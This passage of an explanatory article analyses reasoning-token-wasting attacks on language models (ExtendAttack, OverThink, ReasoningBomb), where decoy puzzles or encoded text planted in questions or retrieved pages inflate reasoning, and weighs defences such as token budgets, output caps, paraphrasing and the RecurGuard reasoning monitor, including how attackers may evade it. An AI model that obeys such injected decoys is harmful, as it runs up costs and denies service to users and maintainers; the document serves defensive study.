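*ExtendAttack* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the user's question but replaces some of its characters with numerical codes, which the model has to convert back before it can start on the task. The attacker can be the user or a third party who encodes part of a document that an application will retrieve. The main experiments altered the questions directly.

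On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, o3's responses grew from 757 tokens to 1,928, about 2.5 times, while its accuracy stayed at 98%. The abstract of the version published at the AAAI conference, by Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives an increase of over 2.7 times. The attack lengthened responses less on AIME problems, which already require long reasoning. o3's responses grew by 1.5 times on the 2024 set and 1.2 times on the 2025 set, where accuracy fell from 90% to 83%. Even on HumanEval, the extra tokens add only about 6 cents per response at $50 per million tokens, less than the cost of reciting the Declaration.

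### Why the papers rank the attacks differently

Each group tested a rival's attack and found it weaker than its own, at least on average or on selected models. Kumar and colleagues report that ReasoningBomb increased o1's reasoning on FreshQA by a factor of 1.12, compared with 14.6 for OverThink. A ReasoningBomb puzzle is normally the whole request, so the model has nothing else to do. In the FreshQA test, the model also had a user's question to answer, and the factor was relative to its normal reasoning on that question. A model can easily ignore a puzzle that seems unrelated to the question, which is why OverThink supplies a reason to solve it. The test is good evidence that ReasoningBomb's puzzles make poor decoys, but it doesn't show much about what a subscriber could do with them. Also, o1 was not among the ten models that Liu, Wang and colleagues attacked.

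The ReasoningBomb paper's comparison favours its own attack over OverThink, which averaged 7,928 tokens. But on GPT-5, OverThink reached 11,301 tokens, more than any version of ReasoningBomb.

Zhu and colleagues found that OverThink's fixed template barely affected o3 on HumanEval, where responses grew from 757 tokens to 787. They suggest that capable models detect the decoy and ignore it. But on o3-mini, the same template raised responses from 822 tokens to 9,096, three times as many as ExtendAttack produced, and accuracy did not fall. It also cut the accuracy of two open models on another programming test from about 65% to 15%. A maintainer cannot infer much about one model's exposure from results on another, even when the same company made both.

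### Cost or downtime?

All four attacks make the model spend tokens on work the task does not need, which HackAPrompt describes as token wasting. OverThink fits the definition best, because Kumar and colleagues say the attacker wants to raise the application's operating costs. They also mention denial of service as a use. The papers by Liu, Wang and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both have denial of service in their titles, and Zhu and colleagues compare their attack to a flood of traffic that crashes a server. ReasoningBomb also differs in its victim, which is the company that runs the model and may not be the maintainer of the application.

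The same technique can be used to make a robot react too late, rather than to cost someone money. Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, put text into a robot's camera view and made its model take up to 6.96 times as long to respond.

Zhang and colleagues classify attacks by what the model generates rather than by the attacker's motive. In "overthinking", the output stays relevant to the task and eventually stops, but is longer than is useful. They put OverThink in this category. In "unbounded drift", the model loses track of the task or fails to stop normally, often because it is repeating itself. The distinction affects the bill because drift can continue until it reaches an output limit.

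The attack papers mostly measure tokens, from which a reader can estimate a cost. ReasoningBomb comes closest to measuring harm to a service. It simulates a server that handles one request at a time and allows responses of up to 32,000 tokens. When a tenth of the requests were malicious, those requests took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 8.52 to 4.28. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so the effect on them could be quite different. Liu, Wang and colleagues kept their tests small to avoid disrupting public services, and Kumar and colleagues limited theirs to reduce the load. Neither group tried to cause a real outage or run up a large bill.

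## Which defences limit the cost, and what do they give up?

A spending cap limits the damage from token wasting even if the maintainer never notices the attack. It stops charges at a fixed amount, whether an attacker, a looping agent or a customer's heavy use caused them. The alternative is to detect the attack and block only that, which would leave honest users unaffected if it worked reliably. A cap protects the money more dependably, but once it is reached, honest users are refused service too.

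### Counting requests

OWASP's 2025 entry on Unbounded Consumption recommends 15 controls. Several, such as watermarking outputs and hiding the model's probability scores, mainly address model theft. To prevent excessive use, OWASP recommends limits on input size, each user's request rate, the running time of expensive operations and the number of queued actions. None of the 15 explicitly limits output length or spending, although a general recommendation to stop any user or request from consuming excessive resources could cover both.

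Limits on input size do little against these attacks because the injected text can be short. The injection that makes the translation bot recite the Declaration of Independence fits within 50 tokens. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, OverThink's decoy puzzle adds about 330 tokens to the input, while the Wikipedia articles in those tests often run to thousands of tokens.

A limit on the number of requests also misses the waste. The table applies o1's averages on SQuAD, the questions about short Wikipedia passages, to 100 requests at $50 per million tokens:

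| | Without the decoy | With the decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Reasoning tokens | 16,000 | 744,000 |
| Cost of reasoning | $0.80 | $37.20 |

A quota of 100 requests a day doesn't limit how many tokens each request uses. According to Invicti, limiting the number of requests is no longer enough on its own, and OWASP's 2026 entry calls for cost controls that take tokens into account, spending caps, and "circuit breakers", which automatically stop an agent when its consumption looks abnormal.

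### A daily token budget

Suppose the maintainer gives each user 50,000 reasoning tokens a day. That normally covers 312 SQuAD questions. With the decoy, six questions use 44,640 tokens and the seventh crosses the limit. The maintainer loses about $2.50 instead of $37.20.

The user only asked about a page that a stranger had edited, but gets no more answers that day. If they had 100 questions, at least 93 go unanswered. The budget has turned token wasting into denial of service, so an attacker who wanted to cut off the user needed only one edit.

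Some budgets would let the seventh question finish. Envoy AI Gateway, software that sits between an application and its model provider, reads token use from the model's responses and checks the total at each request. The seventh request arrives with 5,360 tokens left, so such a check would let it through and refuse the eighth. The overshoot is only about 10 cents here, but it could be far larger if someone sends all 100 requests at once, because they might all pass the check before the first response is counted. To stop partway through the seventh request, the application would also have to cap that response at the remaining 5,360 tokens, and the maintainer would then pay for reasoning that produced no answer.

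The budget also has to include reasoning tokens. If they are left out, an attacked SQuAD question looks almost normal, because the visible answer barely grows. MuleSoft's *LLM Token Based Rate Limit Policy*, a setting in a commercial gateway, counts request, response and reasoning tokens, and once the limit is reached it refuses calls until the current time window ends. Counted this way, each attacked question uses 7,970 tokens, and the seventh still takes the total past 50,000.

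A simple token total counts input and output tokens equally, even though their prices differ. Envoy AI Gateway lets the maintainer define a custom cost calculation, which could give output tokens more weight.

A budget per user doesn't limit the total bill. If a thousand users each use 50,000 output tokens a day, the bill is $2,500 a day, and an attacker with a thousand free accounts can run up the same amount. The maintainer therefore also needs a cap on the whole application, but reaching that cap shuts out everyone, including people who never opened the edited page. OWASP's 2025 advice to "degrade gracefully" offers a compromise, which is to keep part of the service running under heavy load. An application close to its cap could switch from GPT-6 Astra to the cheaper GPT-6 Sol. Users would keep their access but probably get worse answers.

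### Limits on one response or one task

A maintainer can also cap the length of each response. If the cap covers both the reasoning and the answer, a limit of 1,000 tokens holds the output cost of an attacked SQuAD question to 5 cents and still leaves o1 about six times the reasoning it normally uses on SQuAD. But o1 averages 1,300 reasoning tokens on the MuSR murder mysteries, so the same cap would cut off responses to many ordinary requests.

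Kumar and colleagues warn that a user who hits an output limit may pay for an incomplete or empty response. In *RecurGuard*, Aziz and Kibria (2026) put a Sudoku decoy into 100 requests to each of three small open reasoning models. Between 86% and 100% of the requests failed, meaning that the model reached its output limit or wrote fewer than five tokens of answer. Qwen3-8B averaged 8,192 tokens, evidently the limit, and failed every time. OverThink is meant to leave the answers intact, but with smaller models and a firm limit, the requests usually produced no usable answer.

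Reasoning-effort settings are gentler. They tell a model to think more or less without fixing a maximum. Kumar and colleagues tried all three settings on o1:

| Effort | Normal reasoning tokens | With the decoy | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 350 | 4,940 | 14.3× |
| Medium | 750 | 7,310 | 9.7× |
| High | 810 | 10,180 | 12.6× |

Low effort has the worst amplification factor but the smallest bill. At $50 per million tokens, an attacked request costs 25 cents on low effort and 51 cents on high, so a maintainer who compared only the amplification factors would choose the wrong setting. Even on low effort, an attacked request uses nearly 5,000 tokens, which is a lot for a model told to think briefly. The comparison also gives no accuracy figures, so any loss of accuracy for honest users on low effort is unknown.

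Agents need limits on the whole task. Cohen, of Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that companies should set budgets per user and per session, cap the number of steps and tool calls, restrict how many operations run at once, and use timeouts and circuit breakers. A limit of 50 steps would cut the bill for the agent that looped overnight from $100 to $10. But if a legitimate task needs 60 steps, the maintainer spends $10 on an unfinished job that another $2 would have completed.

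### Can a filter recognise the decoy?

Kumar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, three guardrail products that screen text for prompt injections or unsafe content. In tests on MuSR questions, they flagged none of the attacks. Aziz and Kibria found that a small version of Llama Guard missed all 50 of the attacked prompts they gave it. They explain that an ordinary question next to a logic puzzle doesn't fall into any category of harmful content, and that the harm comes from the work the puzzle causes.

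Kumar and colleagues also tried changing the retrieved text before it reached the reasoning model. In filtering, another model, GPT-4o, kept only the material relevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, a model rewrote the text, which can break up the puzzle while preserving the facts. They tested both defences against general-purpose and tailored decoys.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
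|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | General-purpose | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | General-purpose | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | General-purpose | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed badly against the general-purpose decoy. The answers dealt only with the puzzle, probably because the filter kept it and removed the story. The decoy's instructions present the puzzle as essential to the user's question, so a filter that selects relevant material could easily keep it. Users would at least report the problem to the maintainer soon.

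The paper's conclusion calls the common defences "largely ineffective". That is fair for the guardrails but too harsh for paraphrasing, at least for a maintainer worried about the bill. Paraphrasing brought reasoning on the general-purpose decoy below its normal level, with accuracy 10 points lower than on clean text. With the tailored decoy, the paper's text describes the remaining increase as substantial, but in the table reasoning is 1.5 times the normal amount, which is 280 extra tokens, or 1.4 cents. Accuracy when filtering meets a tailored decoy is 40% in the text but 30% in the table. The lower figure is probably right, because the text also describes accuracy as falling by roughly half.

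These results are too limited to support a precise estimate of the trade-off. Accuracy rose from 60% to 100% when the attack was added without a defence, and the paper does not explain why. Every accuracy figure is a multiple of ten, which may mean that the sample was very small. The paper also gives no result for the tailored decoy without a defence, or for either defence on clean text, so a reader can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from the attack and how much from the defence.

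Paraphrasing also uses tokens on every request, including those without a decoy. The inputs in the FreshQA tests average about 7,300 tokens for o1, so a full rewrite would produce roughly that many output tokens, while the decoy adds about 6,600. If the same model paraphrased the input and answered the question, the defence would cost slightly more than the attack. If the rewriting model's output price were a fifth as high, paraphrasing would save money only when more than about a fifth of requests carried a decoy. Including the cost of the rewriting model's input would raise that threshold.

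### Watching the model reason

Aziz and Kibria built a monitor, RecurGuard, that reads the model's reasoning as it appears and stops the response if the model seems to have wandered off into a decoy. It splits the reasoning into chunks of 64 words and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The most useful of its three signals is:

progress = similarity to the user's question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk

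A strongly negative value means the model is repeating earlier reasoning that is unrelated to the question. The other two signals measure how often a chunk resembles recent ones and whether the reasoning is still covering new material. RecurGuard stops the model when all three signals look abnormal for three chunks in a row.

On a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the monitor caught 99 of 100 OverThink attacks and 46 of 50 ExtendAttack requests, in which the model must decode the question before answering it. It raised no false alarms on 150 ordinary SQuAD questions and flagged at most 1% of requests on other clean tasks. The progress signal alone worked as well against OverThink as all three signals together.

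Stopping early saved about 92% of the output tokens in each detected attack. Attacked responses averaged 8,155 tokens, so roughly 650 would remain, less than twice the normal 357. The user still gets no answer unless the application retries without the suspicious page.

A simple token limit also caught all of these attacks, but it flagged 69% of clean programming answers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the token limit, because Aziz and Kibria set it using short question-answering responses and then applied it to code, which is naturally longer. RecurGuard's settings also drew on examples of code, mathematics and summaries. A maintainer who set a separate limit for each type of task would probably get far fewer false alarms.

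RecurGuard's larger problem is that it requires access to the model's reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 provided only summaries of its reasoning, and detection fell to 5 of 30 attacks. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no reasoning text, so the monitor could not run. Aziz and Kibria propose comparing the final answer with the question instead. This method detected all 30 attacks on Sonnet, but only after the model had generated the tokens. In a separate test, it also flagged 89% of legitimate summaries, because a summary resembles the article more than the instruction to summarise it.

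This leaves the monitor least useful to many of the people who need it. A maintainer who runs an open model on their own machines can read its reasoning, but their costs are mostly fixed. Someone who buys Claude by the token gets a growing bill and can't see the full reasoning behind it. Maintainers who rent open models by the token may have both a growing bill and reasoning they can read. The companies that sell closed models can see the full reasoning, so they could run such a monitor themselves. Attackers who know how the monitor works can partly or wholly evade it, although in these tests the version of the attack that fully escaped detection wasted far fewer tokens.

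### Giving the attacker less to work with

The HackAPrompt paper recommends returning only a label where the task allows it, as when an application sorts customer reviews into positive and negative. An injected request for the Declaration of Independence would then get the attacker one word. But this saves the maintainer money only if the application stops the model from writing more, since discarding the extra text afterwards doesn't reduce the bill. The model may also reason at length before giving a short answer, so the restriction works best with a model that does not reason first, or with an output cap that includes reasoning.

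For tasks that do need reasoning, Kumar and colleagues suggest using only the user's question to decide how much to allow. An attacker then can't push the model to a higher effort setting by writing a retrieved page that makes the task look difficult. They did not test the idea, and an effort setting alone would probably not be enough, because o1 still used nearly 5,000 tokens on the decoy at low effort. The application could instead use the question to choose a hard limit, but it would sometimes choose badly. For example, "Who is the murderer?" is a very short question, but how much reasoning it needs depends on the story. The method also offers little protection when the user is the attacker and the question itself is a puzzle that takes many tokens to solve.

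An application can avoid strangers' decoys altogether by reading only material that its maintainer controls. OWASP's 2025 entry recommends restricting a model's access to networks, internal services and other software. A bot that answers questions about one company's products may lose almost nothing under such limits. But a research assistant that can't read the web loses most of its purpose, and a coding agent that ignores other people's README files will struggle to use their code.
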